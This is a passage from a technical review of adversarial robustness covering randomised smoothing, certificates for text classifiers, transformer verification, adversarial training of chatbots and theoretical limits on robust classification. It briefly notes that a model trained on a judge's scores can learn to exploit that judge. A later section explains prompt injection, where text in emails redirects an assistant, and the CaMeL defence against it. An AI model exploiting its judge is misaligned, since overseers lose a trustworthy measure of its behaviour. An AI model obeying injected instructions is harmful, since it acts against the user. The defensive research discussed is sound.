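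Dhar and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on natural and medical images, by up to 7.3 points on chest X-rays. Their ImageNet comparison leaves out diffusion denoising, although they cite it. The table adds it and gives certified accuracy in per cent, with the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
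| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| Best specially trained model in Carlini and colleagues' comparison | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 |
| Diffusion denoising, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| HyCAS, 2026 | 55.6 | 41.1 | 32.7 | 24.8 |

HyCAS scores lower than both 2022 rows at every radius. Its models are much smaller than those used in diffusion denoising, which makes that comparison uneven, but size does not obviously explain why it also scores lower than the specially trained models. The HyCAS paper also understates ordinary smoothing's results. It lists ordinary smoothing at 48.7% for a radius of 0.25 and 36.8% for 0.5, almost exactly what Cohen and colleagues reported at twice those radii.

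The figure for HyCAS at a radius of 2 also needs explaining, because it comes from a model with σ = 0.5, for which the vote certificate stops at 1.9. The other certificate would need a margin of at least 8 in the averaged scores, which would be surprising given how the paper scales them. Ten blocks that can each double a change have a combined bound of 1,024, and the paper brings such bounds down to 2 by scaling the final scores, which shrinks the margins by the same factor.

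HyCAS's results under attack are probably too high as well. Dhar and colleagues kept the internal noise fixed while they built each adversarial example, then tested it with new noise. Averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise would be a stronger test. HyCAS also takes about 15 times as long per run as the network it modifies, and each certificate still needs 100,000 runs.

### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

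Another way to save computation is to weaken the guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes ProxC, which replaces most of the votes with a quick test. The test might approve an input if the model's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. It may approve some inputs whose answer an attacker has changed, but the threshold limits how often this happens.

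The method sets the threshold using unlabelled inputs that were not used in training. In one variant, it runs the full certificate on these inputs and compares the results with the quick test. The allowed rate of false approvals must be lower during calibration than in deployment, because an attacker can raise it. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, by the smoothing theorem, a rate of 2.7% without an attack can rise to at most 5% under attack. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the 2.7% limit allows 26 false approvals.

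The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future inputs, not for any particular one. At the 5% level, no more than about 50 of 1,000 attacked inputs should be both wrongly changed and approved, but all 50 could belong to the same class. The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can give a higher rate. The guarantee requires the original inputs to come from the same source as the calibration inputs. An attacker who finds one vulnerable photograph and submits it a thousand times violates this condition, so the guarantee does not cover this attack.

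Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. The approved share is the fraction of inputs that received a certificate or an approval, whether or not the model's answer is correct.

| Method | Guarantee | Approved share | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | For each input | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Quick test alone | On average | 56.11% | 51 |
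| Quick test, then smoothing if it rejects | On average | 72.35% | 829 |

The quick test takes one run, and the other 50 determine the answer by vote. The combined method certifies slightly more inputs than smoothing, but only because its guarantee is weaker.

### The dimension limit

Smoothing with Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 budgets, but most work on adversarial training uses ℓ∞ budgets. An ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d, where d is the number of input values. The radius of 0.64 therefore shrinks to about 2.9/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4/255 on ImageNet, well below the standard budgets of 8/255 and 4/255.

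Two results from 2020 largely rule out avoiding this loss with another kind of noise. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved that when the noise is independent for each input value, the largest radius that smoothing can certify in any ℓp norm with p above 2 shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d, the same rate as for Gaussian noise. Greg Yang and colleagues reached a similar limit for noise distributions in general, provided the certificate uses only the probabilities of the base model's answers.

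This happens because many tiny shifts are easy to detect together. If an attacker moves all d values by ε, the average shift in the attack's direction is ε, while the noise in that average is only σ/√d. Unless σ is at least on the order of ε√d, the noisy copies of the original image barely overlap with those of the attacked image, and a base model could treat the two sets completely differently. With 90% of the vote, certifying 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would require a σ of 1.36, which is more than the whole range from black to white, and certifying 4/255 on ImageNet would require 4.7.

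Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image has four times the resolution in each direction, averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ and the ℓ2 radius can be four times as large. The ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, which also grows fourfold, so at best the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Current models are far from tolerating this much noise. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell to 44% at σ = 1.

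### Using more than the vote

The theorem uses only how often f gives each answer under one kind of noise around x. Cohen and colleagues prove that certifying a radius larger than R requires more information about f, because for any perturbation longer than R, some base model with the same vote shares has a smoothed version that changes its answer.

One source of information is a second set of votes, taken at a different noise level. If f gives "cat" 90% of the time at σ = 0.5, the worst case is a flat boundary at a distance of 0.64. With that boundary, f would give "cat" 74% of the time at σ = 1. If the actual share is 85%, f cannot have that boundary, and the true radius may be larger. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses a second noise distribution in this way. The added votes require more model runs, and they cannot help if f is linear, because the ordinary certificate is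 then already exact.

Other researchers change the shape of the noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, which certifies a stretched region instead of a ball. This region can cover larger changes to pixels that matter little to the classifier, but no valid certificate can be large in directions where a small change alters the answer. For text, the noise can consist of randomly deleted words.

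## Text and language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers it can compute with. An attacker can darken a pixel by a single brightness step, but can only leave a token unchanged, delete it or replace it with a different one.

Suppose S lets an attacker replace each of ten words with any of eight synonyms. Each word then has nine options, counting the original, which gives 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, variants of the text. A classifier that processes 1,000 texts per second would need about 40 days to check them all. An attacker who can write any sequence of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁰⁰ choices.

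Text is harder to attack than images because a small step away from a token's embedding usually leads to a point that matches no token. In an image attack, every small step along the gradient gives another valid image, so the attack can follow the gradient through a very large search space. A single CIFAR-10 image has up to about 10^3,780 allowed variants when each colour value can change by up to 8/255, so size alone does not explain why text is harder.

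### No distance follows meaning

The number of letters changed in a text is a poor measure of how much its meaning has changed. Changing one letter turns "the film is not good" into "the film is now good", while a faithful rewording may change almost every letter. Distances between embeddings have a similar flaw. Models learn embeddings from context, so words with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings if, like "good" and "bad", they appear in many of the same contexts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a complete formal definition of robustness in discrete spaces such as text an open problem.

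A list of synonyms can define the allowed changes to a text without a distance measure, but synonyms only approximately preserve meaning. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word of a text with a synonym from the WordNet database, and the next token predicted by the language model GPT-2 changed in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be harmless, because a sentence often has several reasonable continuations and a dictionary synonym may not fit the context. With an image classifier, a changed answer can be checked against the correct label.

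### A loss that depends on a judge

A chatbot can answer a request acceptably in many ways, so there is no single correct output y to put into the loss. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge the answer. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out that judges that score single answers are hard to check, because there is no ground truth, people disagree about what counts as unsafe, and the scores are inconsistent from one context to another. A model trained on these scores can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Paulus and colleagues therefore have their judge pick the better of two answers, which language models do more reliably than scoring a single answer.

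The judge model is also used to check whether a reworded request keeps its original meaning. Both the loss and membership of S therefore depend on a model that can make mistakes, whereas for images both are given by formulas that anyone can compute.

A judge's errors matter more when an attack searches over many prompts. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a failure for 1% of acceptable answers. An attack that tries 1,000 prompts will appear to succeed about ten times, even if the model never gave an unacceptable answer. Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if someone can confirm each adversarial example, so when the judge makes errors, even that bound may be wrong.

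### Certificates for word substitutions

Ordinary certificates are possible for a text classifier when S is a list of allowed substitutes for each word. Suppose the classifier gives every word a number and adds the numbers up. The worst text then uses the worst option for each word. For ten words with nine options each, finding that text takes 90 look-ups, instead of running the classifier on all 3.5 billion possible texts.

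Deep networks combine words in more complicated ways. Two 2019 papers, one by Robin Jia and colleagues and the other by Po-Sen Huang and colleagues, independently applied interval bounds to these networks. For each word, the verifier computes intervals that contain the embeddings of all allowed substitutes, then passes them through the network. The proof covers every combination of listed substitutes and takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

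The shape of the enclosure affects how tight the bounds are. Suppose a word has the embedding (1, 0) and its only synonym has (0, 1). The smallest box around both also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the next layer adds the two numbers, the box gives a range from 0 to 2, although both words give exactly 1. Huang and colleagues instead start from the convex hull, which in this example is the line segment between the two points, where the sum is always 1.

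Jia and colleagues also trained their networks on the interval bounds. On film reviews, these networks kept 75% accuracy under an attack that searched the allowed substitutions, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training on texts with random substitutions. The guarantee covers only words on the list, so it does not hold if an attacker uses even one unlisted synonym.

### Certificates for typing errors and inserted text

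Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. A text of 200 characters from an alphabet of 27 has about 10,600 neighbours at distance 1, which is few enough to check one by one. It has more than 50 million at distance 2.

In 2025, Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoided this enumeration by building convolutional classifiers with a known Lipschitz constant for edit distance. If one edit can lower the margin by at most 1, a margin of 2.6 guarantees that two edits cannot change the answer. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network, which made it about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods.

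On AG News, a dataset of news items in four equally common topics, certified accuracy was 38.80% at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. These figures are low, since a program that always answered "sport" would have a certified accuracy of 25% at any distance.

In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a certificate against inserted text for filters that detect harmful requests. If an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a request, the filter checks the full text and every version with the last 1 to 20 tokens removed. It flags the request if it classifies any version as harmful. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so the filter still flags any request it would have flagged without the attack.

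With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, this method certifiably detected 92% of harmful requests and correctly passed 94% of harmless ones. Each additional check increases the chance of a false alarm. If each check independently has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless text, 21 checks will wrongly flag about 10% of harmless texts.

The cost depends heavily on where the attacker may insert tokens. For a text of 50 tokens:

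| Allowed insertion | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 811 |
| Up to 5 separate tokens anywhere | About 2.4 million |

The certificate doesn't cover rewordings, because removing tokens from a reworded request doesn't restore the original. It also doesn't help when the filter misses the original request.

### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

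Most language models are transformers, networks built around attention layers. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query and another token's key is a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values.

Brau and colleagues name attention as the exception among standard layers, which otherwise all have a finite Lipschitz constant. A one-dimensional example shows why. Let each token be a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and let a token x attend to two others, c and −c. The scores are cx and −cx, and the output is c · tanh(cx). Moving x from 0 to 0.01 has the following effect:

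| c | Change in the output | Magnification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 76 | 7,600 |

A larger c makes the scores more sensitive to x and moves the two values further apart. Near x = 0, the magnification approaches c², so no finite constant bounds it for every c.

Real transformers limit the size of their tokens, because the vocabulary is finite and a normalisation step rescales each token. They therefore have a finite Lipschitz constant for the inputs that occur in practice, but it can be far too large to be useful. Normalisation divides by the square root of the sum of the token's variance and a small number, typically 10⁻⁵, so it can magnify a change about 316 times when a token's values are nearly equal. The smallest version of GPT-2 has twelve blocks, and multiplying one such factor per block gives 10³⁰. Hyunjik Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that dot-product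 attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and showed that replacing the dot product with a distance can give it one.

### What makes attention hard to verify

A verifier needs bounds only over S, so an infinite Lipschitz constant does not rule out a proof. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studied how hard it is to find the worst case for a single attention head, one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer. The difficulty comes from multiplying a query by a key when both can vary, not from the softmax. If every number in the tokens can vary within its own range, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens.

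Listed word substitutions are much easier to verify. Once the query's word is fixed, every other word contributes independently. To test whether the output can exceed some number r, the verifier multiplies each word's weight, before normalisation, by its value minus r, and separately picks the option for each word that makes this product largest. The output can exceed r exactly when these largest products add up to more than zero.

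Suppose the options for the first word are a weight of 1 with a value of 2, or a weight of 3 with a value of 1. The options for the second are a weight of 1 with a value of 0, or a weight of 2 with a value of −1. At r = 1, the largest products weight × (value − r) for the two words are 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the largest possible output is exactly 1. For ten words with nine options each, testing one r takes about 740 such products instead of 3.5 billion runs.

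For continuous perturbations, Ataei derives a certificate whose error shrinks roughly with the square of the perturbation's size, while the output's range shrinks only in proportion to it. On the heads of the smallest GPT-2 model, the certificate was always tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

These results do not extend directly to a whole model. After the first layer, each token's numbers depend on all the words, so the options for different tokens are no longer independent.

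### Verifying whole transformers in 2026

Many transformer verifiers use zonotopes. A zonotope describes each number as a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1, and several numbers can share the same unknown. If two numbers are both 3 + β, where β is one of these unknowns, a zonotope gives their difference as exactly 0, whereas intervals give a range from −2 to 2. *NLP Verification* (2024) notes that zonotopes give tighter bounds than intervals. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) describes a procedure that encloses the inputs in a zonotope, encloses each layer's output, and checks that the final set contains no forbidden output. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023), the verifier DeepT used an extended form of zonotope to certify transformers against synonym replacement.

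Verifiers still work well only on tiny models. At VNN-COMP 2026, the winning verifier did not prove more than a third of the properties for even the small vision transformers. The competition's sentence classifier takes as input numbers that a separate model computes from the sentence, so the proofs do not cover that computation.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the first end-to-end verification of a transformer with 124 million parameters, the smallest GPT-2. This claim is weakened because the method replaces the network with a linear approximation, and the experiments don't use a provable bound on the approximation's error. Such a bound exists, but the experiments use a tighter estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 2. No attack found a counterexample in 450 tests, which supports the estimate but doesn't prove it.

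The perturbations are also small, at 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so a set of this size around a text includes no change that someone could actually type. On BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, both heads of the first layer passed every test within such a set. When Zhang and colleagues used a set that enclosed five paraphrases of a sentence, they could certify a head's main attention target in at most 57% of cases. Larger models also take a long time to certify. On a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes, and the method certified 41.1% of cases, although attacks found no counterexample in 90.9%.

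Ladner and Althoff state that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. They propose verifying each block separately, then proving that every possible output of one block lies within the set of inputs covered by the next block's proof. So far, these sets are too small for the proofs to connect. One such set at the sixth layer of GPT-2 would have to be about five times larger.

Memory also limits verification, because standard verifiers keep all their matrices on one graphics processor (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapts methods for spreading the matrices over several processors. This makes it possible to process larger models, but it does not tighten loose bounds.

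### Adversarial training on embeddings

Searching through discrete text at every training step is slow, so researchers often perturb the embeddings instead, where PGD works as it does for images. Early work used this approach mainly to improve accuracy on unperturbed text. In 2019, Chen Zhu and colleagues reported that their method FreeLB raised the average score of the language model BERT on a set of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4.

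In 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues trained five chatbots with 2 to 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests even when an attack perturbed the embeddings. The models also became substantially more robust to attacks that use real text, and they remained about as useful. This training took far less computation than training on real-text attacks.

Experiments have shown this transfer, but nothing guarantees it. A ball around a token's embedding contains many points that correspond to no text, so the training attacker has options that a real attacker lacks. But if the ball contains no other token's embedding, the training never includes a real substitution. A radius large enough to cover harmless substitutions may also cover ones that change the meaning.

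Paulus and colleagues limit attacks to readable text and train the attacker, a second language model, at the same time as the defender. They don't use the min-max formula, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Under that formula, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which they consider too easy. Their attacker gains only when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or the reverse. They report better robustness than earlier defended models, with little or no loss of usefulness, though this again depends on the attacks and judges they used.

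*The Attacker Moves Second* reports that none of twelve published defences for language models withstood adaptive attackers.

### The case that these problems are harder

In their 2025 position paper, Rando and colleagues argue that research has moved from an unsolved problem to problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may bring little meaningful progress.

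Because S and the loss have no formulas for text, two groups can disagree about whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded, even with the same prompt and answer in front of them. The claim that chatbots are harder to defend rests on a comparison with image classifiers. After more than ten years, the best CIFAR-10 network still fails on over a quarter of images under changes of at most 8/255, and a chatbot has to withstand any text. Perhaps the most worrying claim is that robustness is also harder to evaluate on text. Automated attacks on images are strong enough that their failure is some evidence of robustness, but on text they are weaker than human experts, so their failure is poor evidence.

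The argument applies less to narrow tasks. If an attacker on a spam filter can only make substitutions from a fixed list, S is exact and each message has a correct label, so a certificate means the same as it does for an image classifier. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that most defences for chatbots, including training on human feedback, have no provable guarantee. It predicts that verifiers will eventually prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters, but current results on GPT-2 give little basis for estimating when.

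### Guarantees for the system around the model

One defence is to limit the harm a model's mistakes can cause, instead of trying to make the model itself robust. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for assistants that read untrusted material, such as emails, and can act on a user's behalf. These assistants are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text inside that material makes them follow someone else's instructions.

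CaMeL separates planning from reading untrusted material. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another extracts information from the untrusted material but cannot take actions. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against security rules.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. The program has three steps: find the email, extract the address and send the report. Nothing in the email can add a fourth step, because the planning model never reads it. This holds for any email text, so the guarantee needs no limit on the perturbation set. The guarantee is possible because it concerns actions, which a program can check, rather than meaning, which would need a judge.

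The email can still supply a false address. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted source, but it stops the report only if a rule forbids sending it there or requires the user's approval. Someone has to write those rules and keep them up to date. Rules that are too loose let harmful actions through, but users may start approving everything out of habit if the rules are too strict.

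On AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistant tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens. It is poorly suited to tasks in which the next step depends on the material, because the program has to be written before the material is read.

CaMeL also does not guarantee that the information is true. A web page can still cause the reading model to produce a false summary for the user without the assistant taking any forbidden action. When the user is the attacker, as when someone tries to get harmful instructions from a chatbot, there is no trusted request to build a program from. The harm is then in the text of the answer, which the interpreter cannot check for harmful content.

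## How much robustness is possible at all

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench still fails on more than a quarter of test images at 8/255. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known method falls short:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
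3. There is enough data, but finding it takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Theorems support each of the first three for some kinds of data, and another theorem suggests that networks may be too small. All these theorems rest on assumptions that photographs may not meet.

### When accuracy depends on fragile evidence

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares clean accuracy with robust accuracy on a task with one strong feature and many weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh later used such a task to compare attacks. The weak features in the 2018 paper are slightly more informative than those in the example earlier in this report, with a mean of 3/√d instead of 2/√d.

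The sum of the weak features is then right 99.9% of the time on clean inputs, but only 0.1% of the time under an ℓ∞ attack of size twice that mean. The strong feature alone is right 95% of the time in both cases.

No classifier can combine the advantages of both. If its clean error rate is δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. The reason is easiest to see in numbers, for a classifier that errs equally often on both classes:

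1. Of 1,000 clean inputs with label −1, 50 have a misleading strong feature. They combine a strong feature typical of +1 with weak features typical of −1.
2. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 errors on the 1,000 inputs, so it answers "+1" on at most a fifth of those 50.
3. The attacker shifts the weak features of 1,000 inputs with label +1. In 950 of them the strong feature is correct, so they now show exactly the same combination.
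4. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so it answers "+1" on at most a fifth of the 950, or 190 inputs. That is 19% of the 1,000.

Like Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, this limit holds however much data there is, but it disappears if the strong feature is always right. It therefore applies to photographs only if their robust evidence is sometimes misleading in a way that fragile evidence alone can correct.

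In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it with the full datasets. An inherent trade-off would produce this pattern, because a model needs plenty of data to learn fragile features well, but the experiments don't prove that one exists.

The limit also depends on requiring robustness to every perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* analyses models that may fail on a small share of the perturbations in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. A flat decision boundary must be at least ε from the input to resist all of them, but only about 0.04ε away to resist 99% of them in 3,072 dimensions. In the setting the paper analyses, the loss of accuracy under this weaker requirement shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The result is encouraging for random disturbances,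 but not for attacks, because an attacker will search for the remaining 1%.

### Errors that lie close to most inputs

Tsipras and colleagues' limit comes from overlapping classes, but Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, found fragility on a task whose classes do not overlap. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which. Measuring an input's length solves the task perfectly.

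"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network on 50 million points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million new points, yet a PGD search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem covers any classifier. If it errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

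Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function from randomised smoothing. With a 1% error rate and 500 dimensions, this gives 0.10. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a result about how compact a region of a given size can be. Among all regions with the same share of the sphere, a round cap is the one that stays farthest from the other points. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator and is close to nearly every point.

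Lowering the error rate improves robustness very slowly. To double the average distance to the nearest error from 0.2 to 0.4, the error rate must fall from about 4 in a million to 2 in 10¹⁹. The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one using unlimited data and an architecture suited to the task. When they trained the same architecture on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points but still had adversarial examples.

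Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allow any distribution of images with pixel values between 0 and 1, as long as its density is bounded. Let U be the highest density of a class, relative to a uniform spread over all possible images. If the classifier assigns that class to at most half of all possible images, a random image of the class is either misclassified or has an ℓ2 perturbation of size at most ε that changes its label, with probability at least

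1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

The proof takes the region where the classifier gives any label other than the class in question, which fills at least half the space, and extends it by ε in every direction. The extended region covers almost all of the space, and because the class has bounded density, only a few of its images can lie outside that region.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.97%, although two random images of CIFAR-10 size are typically about 23 apart. But U = 1 describes a class of pure noise. If a class used only half the range of each value, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, far above the standard budget of 0.5. For ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even when U = 1.

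The two theorems also define vulnerability differently. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates results about inputs that the classifier gets wrong from results about inputs whose predicted label changes. Gilmer and colleagues prove a result about errors, while Shafahi and colleagues prove one about label changes. Label changes include cases where the perturbation really does turn one class into another, so even a perfect classifier would be "vulnerable" under that definition.

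Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that dimension is not the real cause of adversarial vulnerability. Replacing every MNIST pixel with a 2 × 2 block quadruples the number of values and doubles the ℓ2 length of every image. They prove that it also exactly doubles the smallest ℓ2 budget at which all classifiers fail, so that budget stays the same relative to the length of the image. Enlarged digits with 3,136 values were also far easier to defend than CIFAR-10 images with 3,072. They attribute this difference to the greater complexity of photographs, which are spread more widely through the space of images.

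Finding out what concentration implies for real data requires measuring it. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) treats this as an optimisation problem: among regions that contain at least a given share of the data, find the one whose share grows least when the region is extended by ε. The solution sets an upper limit on the robustness of every model whose error rate is at least the given share.

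*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tests the link between a model's error rate and its distance to the nearest error on image models. If the boundary of the error region were flat, its distance could be calculated from the model's error rate under Gaussian noise. In one example the calculated distance was 0.081 and a search found an error at 0.159. In another the figures were 0.246 and 0.189. Errors under noise and adversarial examples therefore seem closely related for real models, but this does not show that the errors are unavoidable.

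### Distances between real classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on standard image datasets. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. Their figures for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes) exclude a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

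| Dataset | Budget in their experiments | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

If any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class containing the image closest to its input will still be correct after any perturbation smaller than r, half that distance. For example, a cat image is at distance 0 from the set of cats and at least 2r from the set of dogs. After such a perturbation, it is less than r from the cats and more than r from the dogs, so the classifier still picks cat. On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual budget.

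This undercuts Tsipras and colleagues' theorem as an explanation for image classifiers, because the classes in the theorem's task overlap. It is much weaker evidence about what anyone can build. The construction requires every possible image of each class, including images not yet taken, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the full distributions. A dataset with random labels would pass the same test if no two of its images were nearly identical, but nobody could learn to classify new images from it.

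The measurement also covers only photographs in the dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked images that were within 8/255 of the original CIFAR-10 photograph but that most of their raters assigned to a different class. If these images count as members of the class the raters chose, the classes are much closer together than 0.212.

Yang and colleagues attribute the practical problem to poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept about 93% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on training images, but only 43.5% on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to a TRADES network raised its accuracy under attack on test images from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. A fixed limit on accuracy and robustness would not explain why this standard remedy for overfitting helps.

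### The argument from human vision

People recognise most photographs despite small changes, which seems to show that a robust classifier exists. Bubeck and colleagues use this argument against a 2018 theorem by Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues. By that theorem, if a generator with Lipschitz constant L turns Gaussian noise into images, no classifier can resist image perturbations of order L. Bubeck and colleagues infer from human robustness that L may be so large for real images that the theorem allows as much robustness as anyone wants.

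The argument has several weaknesses:

- Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so people have never faced a white-box attack.
- People make mistakes on clean images. Tsipras and colleagues point out that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle features that people ignore. Human vision may therefore show that good robust accuracy is possible, but not that it is compatible with the 99.5% clean accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model.
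- People are not entirely blind to what fools machines. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that computers had given to adversarial images. For most of the images they did so well above chance.

### How many examples robust learning takes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that even when a robust classifier exists, finding it can take many more examples than finding an accurate one. In their model, each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. The two clouds are centred at θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4).

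In the theorem's setting, one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but robustness to an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε requires on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. For a fixed ε, the gap grows like √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, though the theorem does not specify the constants.

The source of the gap is visible in an example where d = 10,000, each entry of θ is 1 or −1, and each value has noise of 5. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results, and uses that average as the weights of a linear classifier.

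| Training examples | Average margin | Typical variation | Loss to an attack with ε = 0.25 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,600 | 10,200 | 47% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,370 | 5,400 | Over 99.9% |

With one training example, the weights are mostly noise. On clean inputs, this noise largely cancels out across 10,000 values. But an ℓ∞ attacker lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise adds up in that sum. Averaging more examples reduces the noise.

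The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm. When there are too few examples, every entry of the learner's best estimate of θ is smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract the whole estimate. The learner then has no information about the label and is wrong half the time.

Schmidt and colleagues also describe a model in which the gap disappears. If every value is either −1 or 1, rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes every perturbation smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first again needs only one training example. Linear classifiers still need many more. This fits the thresholds that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network learned, and the much weaker results on CIFAR-10.

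The theorem is about Gaussian clouds, but its practical lesson, that robustness needs more data, has held up fairly well. Extra images, real and synthetic, account for much of the progress on RobustBench. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, add that most of the extra data needs no labels. They split robust error into ordinary error and instability under perturbation, and a model can learn stability without labels. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

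A learner still needs data when the classes are separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives an example in which many straight lines separate two classes, but only one keeps the full distance from both. A learner needs examples near the edges of the classes to find that line. However, according to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), earlier work proved that a larger training set can widen the difference in performance between robust and ordinary models.

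Bubeck and colleagues consider a shortage of data an unlikely explanation, in principle, for poor robustness. They prove that if one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a number of examples proportional to log N is enough to find one that is nearly as robust. In Schmidt and colleagues' setting, with about 2^d candidates, that is on the order of d examples. But the method compares all the candidates, which could take time exponential in d.

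### How many parameters smooth fitting takes

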